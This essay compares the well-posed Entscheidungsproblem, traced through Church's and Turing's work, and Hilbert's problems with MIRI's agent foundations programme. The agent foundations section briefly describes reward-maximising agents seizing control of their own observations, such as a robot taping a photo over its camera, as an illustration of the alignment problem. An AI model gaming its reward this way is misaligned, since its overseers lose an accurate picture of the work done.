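# Sharp Problems and Open Confusions in Theory-First Research: Hilbert, Turing and AI Alignment

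## What separates a sharp problem from a list of confusions?

Theory-first research seeks concepts and theorems about a thing before anyone can build or test it. Mathematical logicians worked out what computers can and cannot do in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed. In this century, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than its makers. The two efforts started from very different questions. In 1928, the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which asks whether there is a procedure that takes any formula of a certain logical language and decides, in finitely many steps, whether it is valid. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) asks how an agent that can prove it will take action A should reason about what would happen if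 it took action B.

The Entscheidungsproblem needs little explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* offers $\forall x(Fx \lor \neg Fx)$ as a valid formula: everything either has the property F or lacks it, which comes out true whatever F stands for and whatever objects are under discussion. The formula $\exists x\,Fx$, "something is F", is true if F means "is a horse" and false if F means "is a unicorn", so it is not valid. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that would sort every formula correctly. (Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there isn't one.)

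The question about actions A and B takes longer to explain. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. But suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to work out that it *will* take the ten. Then it knows that taking the five is impossible, and it is unclear what comparing the two options means. People make such comparisons every day, but Demski and Garrabrant had no account of how an agent can make them when it is part of the world it is reasoning about.

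### MIRI, agent foundations and deconfusion

Their question belongs to AI alignment, the attempt to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Much of the early theoretical work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the institute's first research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that testing alone cannot establish this, because a capable system will meet situations nobody tested and find solutions nobody imagined. Their example is a genetic algorithm that was given the task of making an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

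Soares and Fallenstein also want a formal understanding, which they split into an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until there is a system to explain, but they thought theorists could already work on the exact statement in 2014.

Agent foundations, the research programme that grew out of this, seeks a mathematical account of agents, meaning roughly things that form beliefs and act on goals. The 2014 agenda covers how to model a world that contains the modeller, how an ideal decision-maker chooses, how to be reasonably uncertain about mathematical facts one hasn't proved, and how to trust a reasoner cleverer than oneself. It also covers how to make systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and learn what people value. Parts of this work later came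 under the headings of embedded agency, the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction or shutdown by its operators. The programme is awkward to classify because, as Alex Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, describes in *Agent foundations*, it studies a real phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical methods, and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

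MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion. In a 2018 post for MIRI, Nate Soares explained it as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He meant the results to give future developers a clear view of the problem, and did not expect them to tell engineers directly how to build an aligned system.

The institute has since shifted away from technical research. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June that year and continue as independent researchers. AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI (2025) dates its main period of technical research from 2000 to about 2022. It now works mostly on public communication and governance, while supporting a small amount of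 in-house alignment research. In October 2026 Soares, MIRI's president, was calling on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

### Three tests of sharpness, and fidelity

The Entscheidungsproblem feels much firmer than the question about actions A and B because it is sharp. We call a problem sharp if its terms are fixed, people agree in advance what would count as an answer, and someone without the author's intuitions can work on it.

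Take the terms. Logicians who worked on the Entscheidungsproblem meant the same thing by "formula" and by "valid". ("Procedure" was a looser word in 1928 and got its exact definition only in the 1930s.) In the question about A and B the trouble lies in the words "would happen". A common way to give them a meaning is conditional probability: how likely is each outcome, given that the agent does B? By definition

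$$P(\text{outcome} \mid B) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and } B)}{P(B)},$$

and an agent that has proved it will do A assigns B a probability of zero. The formula returns $0/0$. Some other reading of "would happen" may well work, but then finding that reading is most of the job.

Either a procedure with a proof that it always works or a proof that no such procedure exists would have settled the Entscheidungsproblem. It is much harder to say in advance what would settle the question of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. Getting the agent to take the ten-dollar bill is a start, but many useless proposals also do that, such as "take whichever bill has the bigger number on it".

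MIRI itself has provided some evidence that people needed the author's intuitions to work on its problems. Soares wrote in 2018 that the agent foundations work had required new hires to be an extremely close fit on research taste, and that newer lines of research let the institute relax this somewhat. This suggests that much of what the problems meant had not been written down. It doesn't prove that outsiders couldn't have worked on them, since every specialised group hires for taste to some degree.

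A question can be labeled a technical problem without being sharp. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein set off certain paragraphs under the label "Technical problem". One of these asks what, formally, the induction problem *is* for an intelligent agent that exists inside its environment, where induction means learning from the past what to expect in future. The answer would itself be the statement of a technical problem, as Soares and Fallenstein openly acknowledge. They contrast this with a case where the problem had already been stated. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that receives one bit at a time from an environment and must predict the bits that follow. The environment may be any computable process, simpler processes count as more probable at the outset, and the predictor's score depends on how well it predicts. This problem is sharp, but Solomonoff's predictor stands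 outside the environment it is predicting, and no real machine does.

This last objection concerns fidelity, which is how well a formal statement captures the worry that prompted it. Fidelity needs to be measured separately from sharpness, because a question can pass all three tests and still fail to capture that worry. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of the "universal measure of intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by how much reward the agent collects across many environments, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. "Which agents score highest?" is a sharp question, but the top scorers are likely to be agents that find a way to seize control of their own observations, like a cleaning robot that tapes a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. Even a perfect solution to this problem would not produce a safe and useful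 machine.

### Confusion and ignorance

Many sharp questions are open, some for centuries, so a question can lack an answer without failing the tests. A traveller who doesn't know what time it is in Tokyo is ignorant, and can look it up. A child who asks whether the time here or the time in Tokyo is the *real* one is confused, and looking at a clock won't help. The child lacks the concept of a time zone, and will probably stop asking after learning it.

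Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he had resolved the confusion without Georg Cantor's talent, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians, Cantor foremost among them, had worked hard to develop. Soares and Fallenstein tell a similar story about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Poe was right about the Turk, which had a man inside it, but his argument was bad. He lacked a concept that more facts about chess would not have given him, the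 idea of a tree of possible moves and replies that a machine could search, which Claude Shannon described in 1950.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing part of the embedded agency series, says that researchers seem to be working with the wrong basic concepts, and cites as evidence that those concepts transfer badly to agents that are part of their own world. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone who describes themselves as deeply engaged with agent foundations, disagrees, putting about 65% probability on "confused" being the wrong description. It argues that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts that bear on agency, and that agency may be rather like life, with many mechanisms and some common principles but no single missing idea. Commenters replied that one could have said much the same about physics before Einstein or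 biology before Darwin.

The commenters seem right that a large and useful literature can coexist with a missing concept. That doesn't show that a concept *is* missing here, and the essay's author sees no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. It is easy to tell confusion from ignorance in the case of infinity because Cantor has been and gone. While the matter is open, to call a question confused is partly to bet that somebody will find the concept. (The two sides are closer than they sound. The author does think there are specific confusions about aspects of agency, such as what it means for one system to reliably allow correction by another, and says in the comments that people are confused about AI alignment.)

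### Earlier accounts of what makes a problem well stated

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, asked whether the AI programs of the day could handle problems that nobody had structured for them first. He listed six marks of a well structured problem. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. One can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. One can represent the possible moves. One can also represent any knowledge the solver might pick up along the way. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation gets the laws of nature right. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation. Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. For example, there is no definite test for whether a design is right,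 and no one can list in advance all the materials an architect might consider (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides).

The agreed test for an answer is a relaxed version of Simon's opening criterion, since people can agree on what would count without having a mechanical check. But Simon did not think his list marked a real boundary. Even finding a proof in formal logic fails to meet his criteria on a strict reading, because a good prover may bring in an analogy or a model from outside the original system. He said it was hardly an exaggeration that there are no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that someone has formalized for a problem solver. If he is right, sharpness comes in degrees, and a problem is usually sharp because people have made it so. Simon also saw the danger in making a problem sharp. A chess program that finds the move with the highest score on its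 evaluation function has solved a well structured problem, but it can still be a long way from winning the game.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described the everyday work of an established science as puzzle-solving. A puzzle in Kuhn's sense has an assured solution, and shared rules limit what the solution may look like. But a problem can be sharp without an assured solution. Hilbert's decision problem was sharp even though nobody knew whether a decision procedure existed.

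The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was interested in the step before any of this, where someone replaces a vague concept with an exact one that does its job. Carnap called the step explication. In a passage from 1950 that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap accepts that nobody can state the old concept exactly, and asks that people make it as clear as they can with informal explanations and examples before replacing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, a good replacement has four virtues, each a matter of degree:

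- similarity to the old concept in its intended uses
- exactness
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps people state laws or connect with established theories
- simplicity, once the other three are in hand

A new definition can be less similar to the everyday concept if it does better on the other criteria. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists excluded them because a concept without whales was more useful.

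Carnap's work on confirmation is an example of an explication that cleared up a confusion. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several harmless-looking principles about confirmation, taken together, imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that the word covers two concepts. In the first sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when it makes H likely to be true, meaning that $P(H \mid E)$ is above some fixed threshold. In the second, E confirms H when it adds support, meaning that $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. If the threshold is 90%, a medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease in the second sense but not in the first. Some of Hempel's principles are about one concept and some are about the other, and the absurd conclusion comes from mixing them.

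Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's general method on grounds of fidelity. He wrote in 1963 that to replace a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject", which leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that in many cases loose language had created the original problem, so nothing is lost when the problem disappears. Some replacements plainly do change the subject, and others plainly do remove a problem that loose language created. Carnap's method has no procedure for telling these cases apart, because he held that an explication can be more or less useful for a purpose but never simply correct.

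"Ill-posed" also has a technical sense, which goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. For Hadamard, a problem is well-posed when it has exactly one solution and that solution varies continuously with the data. Working out the earlier temperatures along a metal bar from its present ones is ill-posed in this sense, because a tiny measurement error can produce an enormous error in the answer. Yet every term in that problem is exact, and anyone with the training can work on it. Hadamard's sense is narrower than the one used in the dispute over alignment research, where an ill-posed question is one that fails at least one of the three tests of sharpness.

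*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* raises the possibility, which it admits it cannot prove, that results in agent foundations never seem to bring the field's goal any closer because its question was ill-posed. Soares, writing for MIRI, offers the defence that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", which would mean that clarifying the question was the work.

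## How sharp was the Entscheidungsproblem before it was solved?

Hilbert and Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem in their 1928 logic textbook and called it the main problem of mathematical logic. The formulas they wanted to test for validity were those of first-order logic. (Hilbert's tenth problem, which people often mistake for this one, is about whole-number solutions to equations.)

The formulas contain variables such as $x$ and $y$, letters for properties and relations, symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for every") and $\exists$ ("for some"). In first-order logic the quantifiers range over objects only, while in second-order logic they can also range over properties. Validity is harder to see when a formula has letters for relations. Take

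$$\exists x\,\forall y\,Rxy \;\to\; \forall y\,\exists x\,Rxy.$$

If $Rxy$ means "x admires y", this formula means that if someone admires everybody, then everybody has an admirer. That is true in any group of people, and the same reasoning works for any other relation, so the formula is valid. It is no longer valid if its two halves are swapped. In a group of two people who each admire only themselves, everybody has an admirer but nobody admires everybody.

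Coming up with those two people took a little thought. A decision procedure has to work without any, and for some formulas such a procedure exists. Suppose a formula has letters for $k$ properties and none for relations (logicians call it monadic). There are $2^k$ possible combinations of those properties, and one object with each combination is enough to test the formula. So if the formula is false anywhere, it is false in some group of at most $2^k$ objects, and a clerk can check every such group. For $\exists x\,Fx \to \forall x\,Fx$, "if something is F then everything is F", the clerk needs at most two objects. The formula is false when one has F and the other lacks it, so the clerk will find that it isn't valid. Mancosu and Zach (2015), in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 Lecture on the Decision Problem*, trace this method to a course that Hilbert and his colleague Paul Bernays gave in the winter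 of 1922–23.

### From Behmann's lecture to the 1928 textbook

The name "Entscheidungsproblem" probably comes from Heinrich Behmann, a former doctoral student of Hilbert's, who lectured on the problem to the Göttingen Mathematical Society on 10 May 1921. Behmann compared proving theorems from axioms to playing chess, where the rules determine which moves are allowed but not which one to make. He wanted rules for choosing moves as well, "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation", and suggested that a machine might one day do the work. He also thought success would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality".

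Several versions of the problem circulated before it was solved. Behmann wanted to decide every mathematical statement, since he believed that logic could express them all. Hilbert and Ackermann asked about first-order formulas, though they added that a solution for second-order logic would settle, in principle, whether any mathematical proposition is provable. Hilbert also hoped to use a decision procedure in his programme of proving mathematics consistent. John von Neumann, who worked with Hilbert's group in the mid-1920s, emphasized whether a formula is *provable* from the axioms of logic. For first-order logic, validity and provability are equivalent, but that became certain only when Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every valid formula is provable.

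Even "valid" had no exact definition. Mancosu and Zach explain that Behmann worked with the intuitive idea of a formula being true in every possible domain. In 1928 logicians still had no formal definition of a model, which is a collection of objects with an interpretation of the formula's letters.

None of this seems to have slowed work on the problem. Leopold Löwenheim had dealt with monadic first-order formulas in 1915, and Behmann, who didn't know of Löwenheim's work, found a method that also covered monadic second-order formulas. In 1928 Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel published a method for a class of formulas that allows relations. It decides whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true under at least one interpretation. Deciding satisfiability is equivalent to deciding validity, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

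Every formula in the Bernays-Schönfinkel class begins with some "for some" quantifiers, followed by some "for every" quantifiers, and has no quantifiers after that. An example is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,(Sxy \leftrightarrow \neg Syy),$$

which describes a barber who shaves exactly those people who don't shave themselves. Suppose a formula of this kind is true in some large town. Keep the people that the "for some" quantifiers call for (here only the barber) and remove everyone else. Whatever was true of every person in the town is still true of every person who remains. So if the barber formula is true anywhere, it is true in a town of one. A barber who lives alone would have to shave himself exactly if he doesn't, so the formula isn't satisfiable and its negation is valid. The general method works the same way: count the "for some" quantifiers and check all groups up to that size.

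Ackermann solved another class in the same year. Four people with no direct connection to Hilbert's group solved further cases: Frank Ramsey in Cambridge, Jacques Herbrand, László Kalmár and Gödel. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote as if the general solution was a matter of time.

Others doubted that such a procedure existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who told an audience in 1928 that nobody should expect such a system of rules, and that this was very fortunate because the system would put mathematicians out of work. That explains why Hardy hoped there was no procedure but is hardly evidence that there was none. Von Neumann also believed there was none, but admitted in 1927 that "no clue whatsoever exists how such an undecidability proof would have to be conducted".

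### The missing definition

Von Neumann was stuck because nobody had defined "procedure". A positive answer didn't require a definition. If Bernays had found a method for all first-order formulas, he could have written it down, and other logicians could have seen that each step was mechanical and checked his proof that the method always gives the right answer. Logicians did this with the partial solutions. A negative answer is a claim about every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet, so proving it requires a general account of what a procedure is.

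The account also has to cover every mechanical method. If a logician defines "procedure" too narrowly and proves that no procedure in this sense decides validity, a mechanical method that the definition missed might still do so. A definition based on what are now called the primitive recursive functions would have had this flaw. Thoralf Skolem introduced them in 1923, and they form a large class of functions on whole numbers that anyone can calculate by rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts that in 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rule and that isn't primitive recursive.

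In a 1917 lecture in Zurich, Hilbert called for a study of what it means to decide a question in a finite number of operations, and predicted that it would become an important field. He had said in 1900 that a proof of impossibility counts as settling a problem. So mathematicians already accepted that a negative answer would settle the Entscheidungsproblem, but before the 1930s nobody could have checked one.

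### Church's definition and Gödel's doubts

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, proposed a definition in terms of a notation he had invented, the lambda calculus. In this notation the number 2 is the expression $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x(x(y))$, which can be read as "apply x twice to y". The instruction "add one" is

$$\lambda n.\lambda x.\lambda y.\;x(n(x)(y)).$$

Substituting 2 for $n$ and simplifying gives $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x(x(x(y)))$, which is 3. A function on whole numbers is lambda-definable if one can work out all its values by substitutions of this sort. Church suggested that these are exactly the "effectively calculable" functions, meaning those that people can calculate by a mechanical method. *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) treats a decision problem as the task of finding an effectively calculable function that takes the value 2 exactly when a given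 proposition is true.

Gödel was visiting Princeton when Church put the idea to him, and he regarded it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". His doubt was understandable. A negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem depends on the claim that every mechanical method amounts to substitution in the lambda calculus, which is far from obvious, even though such substitution is clearly mechanical. Gödel suggested starting instead from axioms that capture what people already accept about calculability. He had his own possible definition, a broader notion of recursive function, but he wasn't convinced that it covered every mechanical method either.

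Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the lambda-definable functions and Gödel's recursive functions are the same. Church took this as evidence that both definitions were right, since two such different ideas had produced the same class of functions. It is some evidence, but the logician Georg Kreisel later asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Two definitions can agree and both leave something out.

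Church also had a more direct argument. Suppose that calculating a function means proving each of its values, step by step, in some system of logic. If each step is recursive, the whole calculation is too. But Church had no good argument that each step must be recursive. He only required the steps to be mechanical, and then interpreted "mechanical" as "recursive", which is close to what he was trying to show.

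*A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) used this definition to give a negative answer in barely two pages. Emil Post, an American logician who had reached similar ideas in the early 1920s without publishing them, objected to the word "definition". He thought Church had a working hypothesis about what people can calculate, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

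### Turing's analysis of a person computing

Alan Turing heard about the problem in 1935 in lectures by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman. Newman recalled telling the class that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and perhaps that a machine could carry it out. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing set out to answer the question "What are the possible processes which can be carried out in computing a number?"

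In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rule, often for a living. Turing imagined such a person at work with pencil and paper, and took away everything that made no difference to the calculation:

- The paper might as well be a long strip of squares, like a child's arithmetic book with only one row.
- The computer uses a finite number of different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart.
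- The computer can take in only so many squares at a glance. To see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, most people have to count the digits.
- The eye moves only a limited distance from one group of squares to the next.
- The computer has a finite number of relevant "states of mind", again because some of an infinite number would be too alike to keep apart.
- The symbols in view and the current state of mind settle what the computer does next, which is at most to change one symbol, look elsewhere and enter a new state of mind.

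A machine can do all of this. Turing's machine has a tape of squares, reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A table specifies, for each state and symbol, what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. For example, a machine with two states can write 010101... for ever. In state A it prints 0, moves right and switches to state B. In state B it prints 1, moves right and switches back to state A. Turing's own version has four states because he kept every second square free for rough work. The machine can also imitate someone who sees several squares at once, by reading them one after another.

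Turing offered a way to do without the term "state of mind", which may sound too vague for a mathematical argument. Suppose the person doing the computation keeps leaving the desk and forgetting everything. Before each break, they must write a note that explains how to do one more step and how to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it consists only of symbols on paper.

Turing acknowledged that arguments of this kind are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His student Robin Gandy thought Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel complained in later life that Turing had ignored the way a mind keeps developing, so that the number of its states might not be finite. Gödel still seems to have accepted Turing's definition of mechanical procedures, since he also called it correct "beyond any doubt". Church said Turing's version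 had the advantage of making the link with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

While preparing the paper, Turing learned of Church's work and added an appendix outlining a proof that their two definitions pick out the same functions. So Church's definition had already been right, and Turing gave a convincing reason to think that nothing was missing from it.

### What a machine will print

Once Turing had an exact definition of a procedure, he could look for questions that no procedure answers. Textbooks often credit him with showing that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. In *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found that his 1936 paper doesn't even contain the word "halt". Turing's machines compute the digits of numbers such as π, so they are supposed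 to run forever. Kleene published a version of the halting problem in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958.

Turing first asked a different question, whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever or print only finitely many. He had shown how to turn any machine's table into a number, so that one machine can work on the description of another, and he had designed a universal machine that can imitate any machine from its description. If some machine D could always answer the question, Turing could build a machine H that runs through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses D to pick out the machines that print digits for ever. H writes down the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage takes a finite time, so H also prints digits for ever and must be on its own list.

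Suppose H is the fiftieth machine on the list. To write its fiftieth digit, H has to work out the fiftieth digit that H writes, which means working out the same digit again, and so on without end. H never writes that digit, but it was supposed to print digits for ever, so D cannot exist.

Turing then turned to a question that looks simpler, whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. Suppose a machine E could always answer this. Take any machine M, and make a series of copies that replace its first zero, its first two zeros, its first three zeros and so on with some other symbol. If M prints infinitely many zeros, then M and every copy will print a 0 at some point. If M prints only finitely many, at least one copy never will. A machine G can use E to test M and then each copy in turn, printing a 0 only if it finds one that never does. E can then test G. If G never prints a 0, M prints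 infinitely many. The same method works for ones, and a machine that prints digits for ever must print infinitely many zeros or infinitely many ones. E could therefore be used to build D, so E cannot exist either.

Hamkins and Nenu give a much shorter proof. They construct a program that takes any program $p$ as input and uses E to find out whether $p$ ever prints 0 when run on its own text. The new program prints 0 if $p$ never does, and otherwise stops without printing 0. The new program therefore prints 0 when run on its own text exactly if it does not, which is a contradiction.

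They also show that the printing question and the halting problem are nearly the same, since any program can be made to print a special symbol just before it stops. They therefore think it fair to say that Turing "essentially" proved the halting result. The halting problem is now the standard example of an undecidable question, but its usual statement and proof came only after Turing had used a closely related problem to answer Hilbert and Ackermann.

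### From printing to validity

To connect machines with logic, Turing wrote a formula for each machine M. Its structure is

$$(\text{Start} \land \text{Moves}_M) \;\to\; \exists s\,\exists t\; Z(s,t).$$

"Start" describes a blank tape and a machine in its first state. "Moves" translates M's table into logic, with one clause for each line. For example, if the machine is in state A and looking at a blank square at one moment, then at the next moment that square has a 0 and the machine is in state B. $Z(s,t)$ means that at moment $s$ there is a 0 on square $t$. The whole formula means that if M starts and moves this way, it prints a 0 at some point.

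If M prints a 0, it does so after finitely many steps. One can then prove from "Start" and "Moves" what the tape looks like after each step until the 0 appears, so the formula is provable. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true under every reading of its letters, including the intended one, so M prints a 0. A procedure that decides which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines ever print a 0. No machine can decide that, so no machine can decide which formulas are provable or, by Gödel's 1929 result, which are valid.

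This shows that no *machine* decides validity. Turing noted that he could replace "machine" with "general process" only if his definition of "computable" was justified, and the justification is his analysis of the person with pencil and paper. The last step from the theorem to Hilbert and Ackermann's question is therefore an argument about what "computable" means.

Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure is also a good example of explication in Carnap's sense. Behmann and others had explained the notion informally, and Turing replaced it with an exact one. The exact notion has been very fruitful. Gödel used it to extend his incompleteness theorems from one particular system to every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. Carnap held that an explication is never simply correct, but Gödel thought this one was. He believed that nobody who understood the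 question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

Logicians still disagree about whether anyone could *prove* that Turing's definition captures the informal notion of computability. Kleene thought this was impossible because the informal notion is too vague to appear in a proof. Several people have since derived the claim from axioms about computation, much as Gödel had suggested to Church. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one then has to be convinced that the axioms are right, which is the same kind of claim as the one being proved.

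### Scoring the problem in 1928 and 1936

The terms of the Entscheidungsproblem were only partly fixed in 1928. "Formula" had an exact definition. "Valid" had no formal definition, but logicians used it in the same way, and Turing could later work with "provable" instead. The serious gap was that "procedure" was undefined. People agreed on how to check a positive answer. They also agreed that an impossibility proof would count as a negative answer, but they could not say what such a proof would look like. The problem easily passed the remaining test, whether people could work on it without the intuitions of those who posed it, since logicians outside Göttingen were solving special cases within a few years.

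By 1936 the Entscheidungsproblem passed all three tests. The impossibility result convinced even the people who had expected the opposite. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that one should expect a computational treatment of logical formulas, and they cut the sentence from their 1938 edition. In 1939 Hilbert and Bernays published an impossibility proof of their own.

The history of the Entscheidungsproblem supports the view that clarifying a question can be the main part of the work. The problem stayed open for eight years after the textbook appeared, and for most of that time mathematicians lacked a clear concept of a procedure. The mathematics may have been nearly ready in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the negative answer already follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of that year, but nobody noticed until the 1960s. Presumably it was hard to notice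 a consequence about all procedures before anyone had said what a procedure was.

Still, Turing had a much better starting point than a general confusion about computation. Only one important word needed a definition, and everyone could already recognise examples of what it meant, such as long multiplication or the clerk's check of monadic formulas. The problem also set a standard for the definition, which had to cover everything a person can do by rule. Gödel could judge Church's proposal by that standard and find the argument for it inadequate, even though the proposal turned out to be correct. Newman believed that Turing's whole investigation began with the lecture on Hilbert's problem. The case therefore strongly supports the view that conceptual work can be the decisive step, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that such work goes well without a fairly sharp problem to guide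 it.

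## Were Hilbert's 23 problems all sharply stated?

Hilbert stated some of his 23 problems precisely, but others are closer to suggestions about where to work. He set them for the whole of mathematics, long before the Entscheidungsproblem. On 8 August 1900, he presented ten unsolved problems at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, and the published lecture contains all 23. They became so famous that solving even part of one brings a mathematician much prestige, according to the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness (2000) in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*.

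### What Hilbert asked of a good problem

Hilbert (1900) began *Mathematical Problems* with general criteria for a good problem. It should be clear enough to explain to the first person one meets in the street, and hard enough to be tempting, but not so hard that it will "mock at our efforts". Its solution has to follow in finitely many steps from exactly formulated hypotheses that are part of the problem. Most of these criteria overlap with sharpness, but difficulty is separate, since a trivial question can be sharp.

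Hilbert liked narrow problems. Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to another, and the calculus of variations grew out of this and similar problems. Fermat's claim that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2 seemed unimportant, but Ernst Kummer's work on it led him to the "ideal numbers" that became central to number theory. Hilbert concluded that people who look for methods "without having a definite problem in mind" mostly look in vain.

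Hilbert also thought that part of mathematicians' job was to make vague ideas exact. When a new idea came from physics or geometry, he wanted them to find its underlying principles and state them as axioms. He admitted that it is often impossible to judge the value of a problem in advance.

### Three sharp questions

The third problem is about cutting up solids. If two triangles have equal bases and heights, one can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into the other. Hilbert suspected that this fails for tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) and asked for a proof. He said it would be enough to find two tetrahedra with equal bases and heights that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after matching pieces are added to both.

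Max Dehn found such a proof so quickly that Hilbert could report it in a footnote. For every edge of a solid, Dehn recorded the length and the angle between the two faces that meet there. A cut creates new edges, but the angles around each one add up to 180° or 360°. If rational multiples of 180° count as zero, the total over all edges stays the same however the solid is cut. This total can differ between two tetrahedra of height 1 that stand on the same right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1. If the top is directly above the right-angled corner, three of the angles are about 54.7°, which is not a rational multiple of 180°, and the total is not zero. If the top is above either of the other corners, every angle is 45°, 60° or 90°, and the total is zero. The first solid therefore cannot be cut up and reassembled into the second.

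The tenth problem asks for a process that decides, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, $x^2 - 3y = 2$ has none, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. Someone who only tried out numbers would never discover this. Like "procedure" in the Entscheidungsproblem, "process" had no precise definition, and without one nobody could prove that no such process exists. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that for any computer program one can write down an equation that has a solution exactly if the program eventually stops. A process that handled all equations would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such process.

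Hilbert's eighth problem is a bundle of questions about prime numbers, and the best known is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which he extended to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood negative numbers, every $s$ at which the function is zero should have real part ½. This matters for counting primes. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

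On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI system Claude. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the method also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a similar statement about a wider family of functions. Alpöge describes the argument as descended from one Stepanov used for an analogous theorem about function fields. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers because that would mean something like differentiating them. Claude suggested using very long chains of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory, as a substitute.

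Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. According to their joint statement, reprinted by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they could do this so fast because Mathlib already contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, then checked the proof with several independent programs.

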